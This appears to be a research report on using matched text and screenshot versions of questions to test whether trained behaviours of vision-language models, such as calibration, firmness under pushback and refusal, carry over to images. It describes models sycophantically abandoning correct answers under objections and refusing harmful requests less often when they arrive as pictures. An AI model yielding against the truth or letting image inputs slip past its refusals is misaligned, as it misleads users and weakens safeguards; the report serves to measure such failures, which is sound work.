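# Matched text and image versions of the same question as a test of trained behaviour in vision-language models

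## What a matched text and image pair is and what it is meant to measure

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it accepts pictures as well as text. The same question can reach it in two ways: as typed words, or as a picture of those words. A matched pair is one item in both forms, with the same content and the same correct answer. Text mode and image mode are the two conditions of the pair, and the modality gap is the difference in accuracy or behaviour between them. (Some papers use "modality gap" for the distance between text and image representations inside a model, which is a different quantity.)

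Most published pairs measure accuracy, meaning whether the model solves the problem as often from the picture as from the text. Pairs can also be used to study safety. In the last phase of training, called post-training, developers try to instil tendencies such as admitting doubt, refusing harmful requests and keeping a correct answer when a user objects. If such a tendency appears with typed prompts but disappears with pictures, anyone who tested it only with typed prompts has overestimated how broadly it applies. But the model may also behave differently because the picture is harder for it to use, and it can be difficult to tell these two cases apart from the model's answers.

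### Two routes into the language model

Typed text reaches the language model's layers in fewer steps than an image does. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The layers then process the sequence of vectors and predict the next token.

A picture needs more processing than text before the language model can use it. An image encoder, which is a separate neural network, cuts the picture into small patches and computes features for each. A connector, usually a small network, turns those features into vectors of the width that the language model uses. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, in the same sequence as the word tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team whose connector merges each two-by-two block of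 features into a single visual token. Extra features from three depths of the encoder also go into the first three layers of the language model. Because the encoder divides a screenshot of a sentence into a grid, the number of visual tokens depends on the size of the picture rather than the number of words, and a patch border may run through a letter.

Models can lose information when they process either version of a question. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, which presents a benchmark of text and image pairs, found that models invented edges in graph drawings when a patch border fell near a crossing. They also found that tokenizers split chemical formulas into meaningless fragments and merge two neighbouring chess pawns, written "PP", into one token. When they split the chess strings more sensibly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored about the same as before (54.0% against 54.2%), perhaps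 because it had never trained on text split that way. Most of these models have had more practice with text than with images, so text mode is not a neutral baseline.

That imbalance comes from how developers build vision-language models. They usually take an existing language model and then train it on images, a method called late fusion. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, describe it as the traditional approach, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that most current vision-language models use it. Qwen3-VL is a typical case. Its developers started with a Qwen3 language model and an existing image encoder, trained only the connector between them on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more before post-training.

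There are a growing number of exceptions. Qwen describes its newer Qwen3.5 models as products of early fusion, which mixes images and text from an early stage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's report on its open model, describes taking a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images together. The team then fine-tuned on text alone and found this was enough to activate the model's visual skills, though the model sometimes ignored the picture, and the team added reinforcement learning on visual tasks. The effects of fine-tuning on text can therefore carry over to pictures, but this result concerns skills and doesn't show whether honesty or firmness carries over in the same way.

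### The dispositions under test

A trained disposition is a tendency that post-training puts into a model, such as giving an honest estimate of its certainty or standing by its answer when somebody objects. It is distinct from a capability, such as the ability to name the capital of Australia.

This report's running example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The user types it in text mode and sends a screenshot of it in image mode. After the model answers, the user types "I don't think that's right" in both modes. The correct answer is Canberra, and the tempting wrong one is Sydney.

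Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers to which it attaches 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compute it by sorting *n* answers into *M* = 10 bins according to confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

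Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about Australia, and its answers fall into four bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
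| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 35% | 10 | 4 (40%) | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11. This model is overconfident at the top of the scale and slightly underconfident at the bottom, and both add to the ECE.

Pushback is a user's objection to the model's answer. It is misleading if the answer was right and corrective if the answer was wrong, so "I don't think that's right" can be either. The flip rate is the share of answers that change after the user gives an opinion or objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. That figure does not show how many of the flips were improvements. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticise flip rates in general for counting corrections and capitulations alike.

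The remedy is to measure the two directions separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this, calling changes from right to wrong regressive and changes from wrong to right progressive. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) define a yielding rate, the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong under pressure, and an updating rate, the share of initially wrong answers that evidence corrects. They tested four small models on typed text alone. When the user objected by naming a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?", the average yielding rate ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. When the user instead supplied a reference note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their errors.

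*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The bare objection in the Australia example is therefore a reasonable test of misleading pushback but a poor test of corrective pushback. To test corrective pushback, the user should offer a reason or at least name Canberra. Huang and Zhang compared how ten models ranked under objections that assert the opposite verdict and under objections that merely challenge the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A pair that changes the wording of the objection along with the modality would therefore be close to useless.

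Truthfulness is a model's tendency to assert what is true, as far as it has the information to know it, when something encourages a false answer. That could be a popular misconception, a misleading passage or a user's evident wishes. Truthfulness is therefore narrower than accuracy. Two of the question sets that Ma and colleagues use illustrate the difference. PopQA asks about little-known people and things, so a wrong answer usually means that the model does not know. TruthfulQA asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs, so the model may be repeating a popular error when it answers wrongly. In the running example, the answer "Sydney" would worry somebody studying truthfulness. If the model instead misreads the country in the screenshot as "Austria" and replies "Vienna", it has correctly answered the misread question.

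### Three grades of matching

How much a difference between the modes can show depends on how closely the text and image versions match. The strictest match is rendered text, where the picture contains exactly the same words as the typed version. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) built pairs of this kind from existing question sets on general knowledge, science and arithmetic, plus newly generated systems of equations. They drew the text in black DejaVu Sans on a white background at 200 dots per inch, and left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained LaTeX code. To check that each model could read the pictures, they also asked it to transcribe them, and for their main comparison kept only the items on which it got every letter and digit right.

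Rendering a question's text as an image keeps the words, their order and the correct answer the same. The input changes from text to image, and the number of tokens and all the typography, including font, size, colour and line breaks, can change too. Xuan and colleagues use a slightly different setup from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, in which the question accompanies a figure. In one condition the user types the question and attaches the figure, and in the other a single picture contains both. Only the words change from text to image in this setup, because "text mode" already includes the figure as an image.

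A looser grade is equivalent notation, in which text and picture express the same facts in different systems. A graph can be a drawing of dots and lines, or an adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which dots connect. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *IsoBench*, assembled 1,887 items on this principle, across four areas:

- 896 questions about mathematical functions, each as a plot, as LaTeX and as code;
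- 457 chess items, each as a picture of the board and in three text notations;
- 384 graph problems, each as a drawing, as a matrix and as a short story (can one drive from this city to that one?);
- 150 physics and chemistry questions with figures, which belong to the loosest grade.

The instruction stays the same across versions. Ideally, the versions are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one mapping turns any of them into any other.

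The chess items do not quite reach that ideal. One text version is the record of moves, which contains more information than the picture because a reader can work out the final position from the moves but not the moves from the final position. Another is a string in a notation called FEN, which lists where the pieces stand. Asked who won, GPT-4 Turbo was right 86% of the time from the move record, 50% from the position string and 54% from the picture. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 70%, 8% and 46%. Fu and colleagues report a chess average for GPT-4 Turbo of 42.8% with text and 27.6% with images, and the text figure matches the mean of its two move-record scores. With position strings as the text version, that mean would be about 27.5%, and the modality gap would vanish. These models are old, but their age does not affect the lesson for test design, which is that accuracy can differ more between two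 text notations than between text and a picture.

In SEAM, Tang and colleagues match text and image more strictly, using only fields that have a standard notation in both forms and software that converts one into the other. Chess positions appear as FEN strings and boards, molecules as SMILES strings (a one-line code for chemical structure) and structural diagrams, music as ABC notation and staves, and graphs as matrices and drawings. The 3,200 items are split evenly across 16 tasks. Each item has four options and can be solved from either form alone, and the researchers tuned the wrong answers to keep the difficulty moderate. Some small mismatches remain. For instance, a FEN string records whether a player may still castle and a board does not, though Tang and colleagues judge that this affects very few items.

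Even with this care, the gap between text and image scores depends heavily on the field. GPT-5 scored 71% on chess strings and 75% on chess boards, but 81% on music in ABC notation and 34% on staves. Such a spread is hard to attribute to images in general. Equivalent notation keeps the underlying facts the same, but the symbols can differ in how familiar they are to the model and in the steps it needs to reach an answer. The picture is sometimes the easier version. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, asked models to count rectangles and trapeziums, given either a drawing or the shuffled lines of code that produce it. The two main model families they studied did far better with the drawing.

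SEAM's design also allows item-by-item comparison. Tang and colleagues count how often a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question and compare that rate with the rate expected by chance. Two independent solvers that are each right with probability *p* would agree on a four-option question with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3, or 52% when *p* is 0.7. For most of the 21 models tested, agreement was closer to the chance rate than to 100%. A model can therefore have similar overall accuracy in the two modes and still answer many individual questions differently.

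Tang and colleagues avoid screenshots of text because, they argue, these mainly test symbol recognition. That seems right for a study of reasoning, but screenshots are arguably better for a study of dispositions. A researcher testing whether a model stays honest when the input format changes would want everything else, including the exact wording, to stay the same.

In the loosest grade of pair, a written description replaces a photograph or figure. The question, options and correct answer stay the same, but the information changes because whoever writes the description has already interpreted the image and chosen what to mention. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the figures in their science questions, but its descriptions often included reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated the scores. One of them then wrote the descriptions by hand and tried to add nothing. GPT-4 Turbo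 answered 95% of the chemistry questions correctly with those descriptions, compared with 69% with the figures. Part of that difference may well arise because the describer had already picked out the relevant details. If a model also sounded more confident with the description, that would be weak evidence about its calibration.

### When the picture is also harder

Rendering the question's text as an image removes most of these objections, but the model may still know the answer less reliably when it reads the question from a screenshot. For testing dispositions, this is the most important objection.

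Calibration is the first example. Suppose the table above is the result in text mode, and that in image mode the model states the same confidences but gets only 22 of the 40 answers in the top row right instead of 32. ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.21, although the model's way of stating confidence has not changed. Arguably, a well-calibrated model should notice that it is more likely to be wrong and lower its confidence, so the rise in ECE alone cannot settle whether the trained behaviour has changed. Xuan and colleagues found higher ECE on IsoBench's images than on its text for most models, but mostly where accuracy had also fallen.

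Pushback raises the same difficulty, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) supplies useful terms for it. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the user's suggested answer, measured in log-probability. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. An answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user objects that it is Sydney. In text mode, Canberra leads by 4 and the objection pushes by 3, so the model keeps its answer. In image mode, Canberra leads by only 2, so the same push of 3 flips the answer, even though the model is no more deferential. If the lead had stayed at 4 and the push had grown to 5, the answer would also have flipped, but because of a real change in the model's tendency to defer. Someone who sees only the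 final answers cannot tell these two cases apart.

There is good evidence that a model's answer is easier to change when it has only a small lead over the alternative. Huang and Zhang asked models about moral vignettes, drawing 21 answers per vignette to measure how consistent each model was. A mild challenge moved verdicts about 37 percentage points more on vignettes where the answers were clearly split than on those where all 21 agreed, and a stated contrary opinion moved them about 40 points more. A screenshot that only made a model's answers less consistent could therefore plausibly raise its flip rate a lot.

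Uncertainty does not explain everything, though. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 still shifted by 17.5 points under the contrary opinion on vignettes where all its sampled answers had agreed. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 32B gave way on 52.3% of medical diagnosis questions overall, and still on 48.9% of those where it had shown no uncertainty. Both experiments used only text, but they show that a difference in flip rates between the text and image versions could come from difficulty, disposition or both.

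Whether capitulation differs between text and images can depend on the denominator. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 typed questions right and gives up 16 of those answers under pushback, and gets 60 of the matching screenshots right and gives up 12. Capitulation falls from 16% to 12% of all conversations but stays at 20% of initially correct answers. Even the second comparison is imperfect, because the 60 questions answered correctly as screenshots are probably easier on average than the 80 answered correctly as text.

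Some answers also change when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation without the objection and subtract the changes that occur anyway. On their longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any pressure. A matched pair needs this control in each mode, because a model that is unsure what a picture shows may change its answer on a second look without any social pressure. A reading check catches a model that misreads a country's name as "Austria" and answers "Vienna". It does not correct for a lead that has shrunk from 4 to 2, so researchers also have to compare questions on which the model is equally likely to be right in both modes.

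## Three explanations of why a model behaves differently when the question is a picture

Suppose a model stands by its answer "Canberra" when the user types a question about Australia's capital, but gives it up when the user sends the same question as a screenshot. Researchers have explained differences like this in three ways. The text-bound account is that training tied the behaviour to typed language, so pictures only partly trigger it. The difficulty account is that the picture makes the task harder and the model less certain, so it makes more mistakes and is right to give way more often. The artefact account is that details of the test, such as an odd font or the presence of an attachment, cause the difference. Several of the researchers combine parts of these accounts, and most of their evidence concerns accuracy or refusal rather than stated confidence or how firmly a model stands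 by its answer.

### The disposition belongs to text

Put as an argument, the text-bound account runs as follows:

1. Developers instil dispositions such as refusing, or standing by a correct answer, mostly with typed examples.
2. Training on images comes later and is thinner.
3. A disposition is most reliable on inputs that look, inside the model, like the examples that taught it.
4. A picture and its typed equivalent produce different internal states, even when the model understands both.
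5. So a picture triggers the disposition less reliably than typed words do, even when the model has understood the picture.

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two premises to explain why models side with mistaken users more often when they see an image than when they read a description of it. It attributes this to "pipelined" training, meaning late fusion with a comparatively short phase of image training. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the separation between image and text representations weakens safety awareness learned from text.

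In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for a more specific version of this explanation, applied to refusal. They argue that the disposition to refuse is present for images but not triggered, rather than missing. When they pushed a model's internal state far enough in a direction derived from typed prompts, the model refused even harmless image prompts. They conclude that the mechanism for refusing still works, but that most harmful image inputs don't move the internal state far enough to trigger it.

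The premise about staged training fits some recent models well. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of fine-tuning with nine text samples for every multimodal one, over about 190 billion tokens. A second stage, meant to integrate the modalities, used about 36 billion. But the prompts came from fields such as mathematics, coding and science, so these figures reflect the balance of text and multimodal data in reasoning training, not in training for honesty or firmness.

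Other models fit this explanation less well. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from an already trained language model and vision encoder. Its main training stage then contains about as many image tokens (0.95 trillion) as text tokens (0.92 trillion), so "thinner" describes that stage poorly. But pre-training token counts can't confirm or rule out the explanation, because it concerns where the disposition came from. A trillion image tokens could still include very few examples in which a user wrongly disputes what a picture shows.

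The most direct evidence for the account comes from inside the models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for "safety neurons", individual internal values that cause the model to refuse. They tested each candidate by replacing it with its average on harmless requests and checking whether refusal became less likely. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model with typed harmful prompts, under 0.01% of the total, but between zero and nine with harmful images and a neutral typed question.

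They then switched off each set and gave the models harmful images with the neutral question. Switching off the neurons found with text cut refusals by about 20 percentage points on average, while switching off those found with images had no consistent effect and increased refusals in some models. So even when the harm is in the picture, refusal seems to depend largely on a pathway that typed prompts also use. This is the expected result if the text-bound account is right, although finding the neurons with typed prompts does not prove that training on typed prompts gave them this role.

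Two of Li and colleagues' results complicate the text-bound account. First, the same asymmetry appeared in the four models released as natively multimodal, which counts against the order of training as the whole cause. The first premise survives, because these models may still have had mostly textual safety training. Second, all ten models refused more often when the picture contained the harmful request as words than when it showed a harmful scene. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words reactivates the model's text pathway. The words may also state the harmful aim more plainly than a photograph does. Under either explanation, a proponent of the text-bound account should probably expect a smaller gap for a clean screenshot of a question than for a photograph.

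### The picture makes the task harder

The difficulty account needs no change in the disposition at all:

1. Reading a question from a picture adds steps at which the model can lose information, or can take in the words but make poorer use of them.
2. A model that has lost information has weaker grounds for its answer.
3. A model with weaker grounds should be less confident and should give way more easily when someone objects.
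4. So a model with exactly the same disposition in both modes will make more errors, and yield more often, in image mode.

The third premise makes this more than an excuse for poor performance, because it implies that some of the extra yielding is correct. Suppose the model is choosing between Canberra and Sydney, and treats a user's objection as four times more likely when its answer is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the objection divides the odds on its answer by four:

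$$\text{odds after objection} = \frac{\text{odds before}}{4}$$

In text mode, the model is 95% sure the answer is Canberra, which is odds of 19 to 1. The objection divides those odds by four, to 4.75 to 1 or about 83%, and the model keeps its answer. In image mode, the type is blurred and the model is only 70% sure, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. The objection again divides the odds by four, to 0.58 to 1 or about 37%, and the model switches. The model would be showing a real change in deference only if the objection divided the odds by a different number in each mode.

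Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) state the first premise most clearly in *VISTA-Bench*. They compare the same questions as text and as images across more than 30 models, and attribute the gap mainly to "limited perceptual robustness" because it widens when the type is small or imitates handwriting. They measured only accuracy, so they do not argue that a model with weaker grounds for its answer yields more readily.

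In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) present evidence that content can be hard to recognise, not just hard to read. They replaced some of the words in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with pictures of the things named, such as playing cards for "cards". Accuracy fell in all 42 models, by 19.6 points on average. Some of that fall may reflect ambiguous pictures, since two human annotators, choosing among options, picked the intended concept for 92% and 89% of a sample.

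When Hua and colleagues used pictures of the *words* instead, the drop was much smaller. They infer that most of the loss came from recognising objects and scenes rather than from receiving information as an image. This supports the difficulty explanation in general but limits how much it can account for in the strictest matched pairs, where the picture contains only clear type. If a model reads a clean screenshot almost as well as typed text, difficulty can explain a large difference in behaviour only if the model was already close to changing its answer.

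Pi and colleagues' explanation fits both this account and the text-bound one. They trace the problem to staged training, which they say works by making the model less confident about images. As evidence, they note that models changed their answers more often as the images got blurrier. Blurring an image makes the task harder without changing the model's training, so this result supports the claim that difficulty increases yielding, but it doesn't show that training history caused the original difference. If staged training works only by lowering confidence, the model would be just as firm with an image as with text whenever it was equally sure of its answer, so its firmness wouldn't really be tied to text.

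### The test creates the gap

The artefact account is about what researchers change by accident when they turn a question into a picture:

1. Moving a question from text to image also changes the typography and layout, adds an attachment, and may prompt a different style of answer.
2. Models react to these features even when they carry no information about the question.
3. A test usually fixes one version of them, often one that looks unlike the documents in the model's training data.
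4. So the measured gap includes the effects of that choice, and another reasonable choice could shrink it, remove it or reverse it.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue this for accuracy in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They report that the font alone can change accuracy by up to 47 points, and that models often give much shorter answers to images, leaving out the working in which they would have caught their mistakes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue it for refusal in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. They report that attaching a blank white picture to a typed request made some models refuse many more harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, while others hardly changed.

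The account is strongest for plainly arbitrary features, such as the font. It is less clear for short answers. If a model stops working through problems when given an image, that would also affect ordinary users, and Sun and colleagues trace this behaviour to how developers train models to respond to images. Working step by step could equally be a trained habit that text triggers more reliably, which is the text-bound account. Attachments may be a similar case, because safety training might have taught some models that requests with pictures are riskier. Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their experiments cannot rule this out.

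Researchers also disagree somewhat about the remedy. Sun and colleagues recommend explicitly asking the model to reason step by step when the input is an image. Hua and colleagues tried such prompts on three models and found no reliable benefit. The gap grew by about three points for one model with 4 billion parameters and shrank by a similar amount for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. One team used rendered text and the other used pictures of objects, so both could be right about their own material. But it is too early to assume that longer answers remove the gap in general.

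### What each account predicts

All three explanations predict that a model will behave differently on the text and image versions of a question, so tests have to target the points where their predictions differ. The table shows what each explanation, on its own, predicts about the gap in a disposition such as refusal or firmness under pushback.

| Check | Text-bound | Difficulty | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
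| Keep only pictures that the model transcribes perfectly | Gap remains | Gap shrinks, and vanishes if misreading was the whole problem | Gap mostly remains |
| Two-pass condition: the model transcribes the picture, then answers from its transcript in a new text query | Gap closes | Gap closes, except where the transcript has errors | Gap closes |
| Blank picture attached to the typed question | Little or no change | No change | Behaviour shifts, if the attachment matters |
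| Compare items of equal difficulty | Gap remains | Gap vanishes | Gap may remain, and varies with font, layout or attachment |
| Train the disposition with text only, then test both modes | Text mode improves much more | Both modes improve equally at equal difficulty | Both modes improve, and the remaining gap depends on presentation |

If a model transcribes the picture perfectly but still behaves differently than it does with the text version, misreading does not explain the gap. Other difficulties in processing the picture could still explain it, as could the presence of an attachment or a habit of answering images briefly.

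All three accounts predict nearly the same result for two-pass answering, which is that the gap closes. The second query is typed, so it triggers the disposition trained on text, gives the model no picture to struggle with, and contains neither the font nor the attachment. Two-pass answering is therefore informative mainly when the gap remains. If the transcript is wrong, the model misread the picture. If the transcript is right, the likely cause is something it leaves out, such as layout, or something about the procedure itself.

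**A blank attachment** leaves the question as typed text, so it is easy to read and the disposition should still work. Hua and colleagues tested accuracy this way by adding plain white images to the full text. Scores stayed within one point of text alone, as the difficulty account predicts. A disposition can still change when accuracy does not, as the refusals of harmless requests suggest. The text-bound account's prediction is also less certain than the table implies. If adding any image at all shifts the model's internal state away from the region that triggers refusal, a blank picture could weaken refusal too. A blank picture that makes a model refuse more would be much harder to explain on that account.

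The text-bound and difficulty accounts disagree most sharply about what happens when the typed question and the screenshot are equally difficult. If the model is equally likely to answer both correctly, and favours its answer over the alternative by the same margin in each, the difficulty account cannot explain a difference in yielding. The artefact account may or may not predict a difference, depending on the artefact. A font that affects the model by being hard to read will stop mattering once difficulty is equal, but an attachment that makes the model more cautious may still matter.

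Text-only training tests the text-bound account most directly, because it controls where the disposition came from. Suppose researchers use only typed conversations to train a model to resist mistaken objections. On items that are equally difficult in both modes, the share of correct answers it abandons falls from 30% to 10% in text mode. If the share also falls from 30% to 10% in image mode, the training has carried over fully. If it falls only to 25%, a quarter of the benefit has carried over, which strongly supports the text-bound account. If difficulty differed between the modes, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the same change in firmness can save many answers that were close to flipping but few that were not.

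Some evidence suggests that skills can pass this test. The Qwen team used text-only data in one stage of post-training, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes significant gains in reasoning on both text and multimodal tasks. Like the Kimi K2.5 result, this concerns skills rather than refusals. Reasoning helps once the model has extracted the facts from a picture, but the model refuses only if the picture triggers the refusal.

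Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on neutral questions about threatening images, without safety labels, and the models became harder to manipulate with image-based attacks. They updated only the language model, not the image encoder. This suggests that training can change how a model responds to harmful images without improving its visual perception, though it does not show how much of a disposition learned from text carries over to images.

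### Why the accounts can be true together

The accounts describe different influences on behaviour, and one model can be subject to all of them. Let *B* be the rate of some behaviour, say abandoning a correct answer. It depends on the strength of the disposition *d*, the difficulty of the item *h*, and the presentation *p*. With subscripts for image mode and text mode, the raw gap is

$$\text{raw gap} = B(d_I, h_I, p_I) - B(d_T, h_T, p_T)$$

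All three inputs can change at once, but the experiment returns a single number. Three models could show the same raw gap, each abandoning 15% of its correct answers in text mode and 27% in image mode, for different reasons. One might give more weight to objections when the question is a picture, another might read the screenshot badly, and the third might answer screenshots in a single word without working out why the answer is right. In Bayesian terms, an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and all three explanations make such a gap probable.

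The influences can also act in sequence. Brief image training could leave a model poor at reading pictures, which would lower its confidence and so make it yield, roughly as Pi and colleagues propose. Training and difficulty would then both be causes, and the remedy would depend on whether training also affects yielding in some way other than through difficulty. Better reading would be enough to fix the effect that comes through difficulty, but fixing any other effect would probably require training the disposition on images as well.

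Finally, the influences can have opposite effects. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful typed requests. When the requests arrive as pictures, the weaker trigger lowers the refusal rate by 20 points, but the attachment makes the model more cautious and raises the rate by 20 points. The raw gap is zero, and a researcher who looked only at this gap would wrongly conclude that refusal carries over perfectly to images.

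## Does the difference remain when the model can read the text?

The simplest version of the difficulty account is that the model misreads the picture. Researchers can test this with a reading check, which keeps only the items the model transcribes correctly. On those items, nearly every model tested so far still shows a difference between text and image mode, though its size varies greatly. Almost all of this evidence is about accuracy rather than honesty or firmness.

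### One question in three forms

Van Sprang and colleagues built their test, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), around this check. They give the model each question as typed text, as a picture, and in a mixed form. For multiple-choice questions, the mixed form has the question as a picture and the options as typed text. For open-ended problems, it has the background as a picture and the final question as typed text. In a separate request, they ask the model only to transcribe the text.

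Three of the four question sets are existing tests: MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). Models may have met these questions as typed text during training, which would favour text mode for a reason unrelated to how well they use pictures. The researchers therefore generated 150 new puzzles, called SoEBench, which no model can have memorised. Each puzzle has three to five letters standing for whole numbers from 1 to 9, clues such as 2A + B = 15, and a final expression to evaluate. Only one set of values fits each puzzle's clues.

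Two scores summarise the results. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms, right or wrong:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all three forms}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) starts from the questions that the model gets right in at least one form, and gives the share of these that it gets wrong in another:

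$$\mathrm{CFR} = \frac{\text{questions right in one or two forms}}{\text{questions right in at least one form}}$$

Suppose a model answers five questions about capital cities:

| Country | Typed | Picture | Mixed | Same answer? | Forms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | yes | 3 |
| Turkey | Ankara | Ankara | Ankara | yes | 3 |
| Canada | Ottawa | Ottawa | Toronto | no | 2 |
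| Kazakhstan | Astana | Almaty | Almaty | no | 1 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | Rio de Janeiro | Rio de Janeiro | yes | 0 |

Three of the five rows agree, so the RER is 60%. The model gets four questions right in at least one form and gets two of those wrong in another, so the CFR is 50%. The Brazil row raises the RER because the model is consistently wrong, but it is not counted in the CFR.

### Perfect transcripts, different answers

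Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models. In the table below, the first two columns of results are averages over the four question sets, and the last two show accuracy on MMLU alone. All figures are percentages and cover only correctly transcribed items.

| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU, typed | MMLU, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 90.1 | 85.1 |
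| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 73.6 | 23.9 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
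| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 56.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 61.1 | 32.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |

Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, fails in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it can solve in another. The bottom of the table is less informative. A model that guessed at random among four options would give the same answer three times on only one question in 16, or about 6%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny does little better than guessing even on typed MMLU questions, so its low agreement mostly reflects its inability to do the task.

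Removing the misread items changes average agreement very little. The biggest change is for Gemma 3 4B, from 52.3% on all items to 53.9% on correctly transcribed ones. This is partly because few items were misread, with 13 of the 15 models transcribing more than 90% of the pictures perfectly. Misreading therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement for clean black type on a white background.

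The new equations are also meant to rule out memorisation. The results give mixed support to Van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion that models inherently do better with text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87% of the puzzles as text and 75% as pictures, and Gemma 3 12B solved 84% and 76%. But six of the 15 models did better with pictures, including InternVL3-2B, which solved 14% as text and 33% as pictures. Several of the other differences are only one or two puzzles out of 150. The results more strongly support the claim that answers depend on the form. GPT-4o-mini was right on 65% of the typed puzzles and 62% of the pictures, but it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 39%.

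A harder version, REST+, shows what the reading check can achieve. It takes 1,085 MMLU questions and draws each one ten times, varying the font, the colour and the resolution. At 50 dots per inch, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57% of the pictures perfectly, compared with 94% at 200 dots per inch. Its agreement on all questions was correspondingly lower at 50 dots per inch, at 54% against 76%. On correctly transcribed items the difference disappeared (79% and 77%), so low resolution seems to have hurt this model by making the words illegible to it. GPT-5-mini behaved differently. Even when its transcripts were perfect, its agreement was 75% at the lowest resolution and 84% at the highest, so poor image quality can apparently affect the answer without causing a single error in the transcript. (Whether fonts matter in the same way is disputed.)

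### What a correct transcript leaves open

A perfect transcript shows that the model can recover the words when asked to, but not that it recovers them equally well while solving the problem, because transcribing and solving are separate requests. Models can also use their knowledge of language to guess a word they see poorly, such as the last word in "the capital of Austral...", and they may have memorized well-known test questions. The equations are a better check, because the model can't infer from context whether a blurred digit is a 3 or an 8.

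The model may also read the words in an image correctly but use them less well than typed text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports a related result, in which models could transcribe images of evidence passages almost completely but used them differently from the same passages as typed text. A reading check alone therefore can't show whether a difference in answers comes from a disposition tied to text or from the question being harder to reason about as an image.

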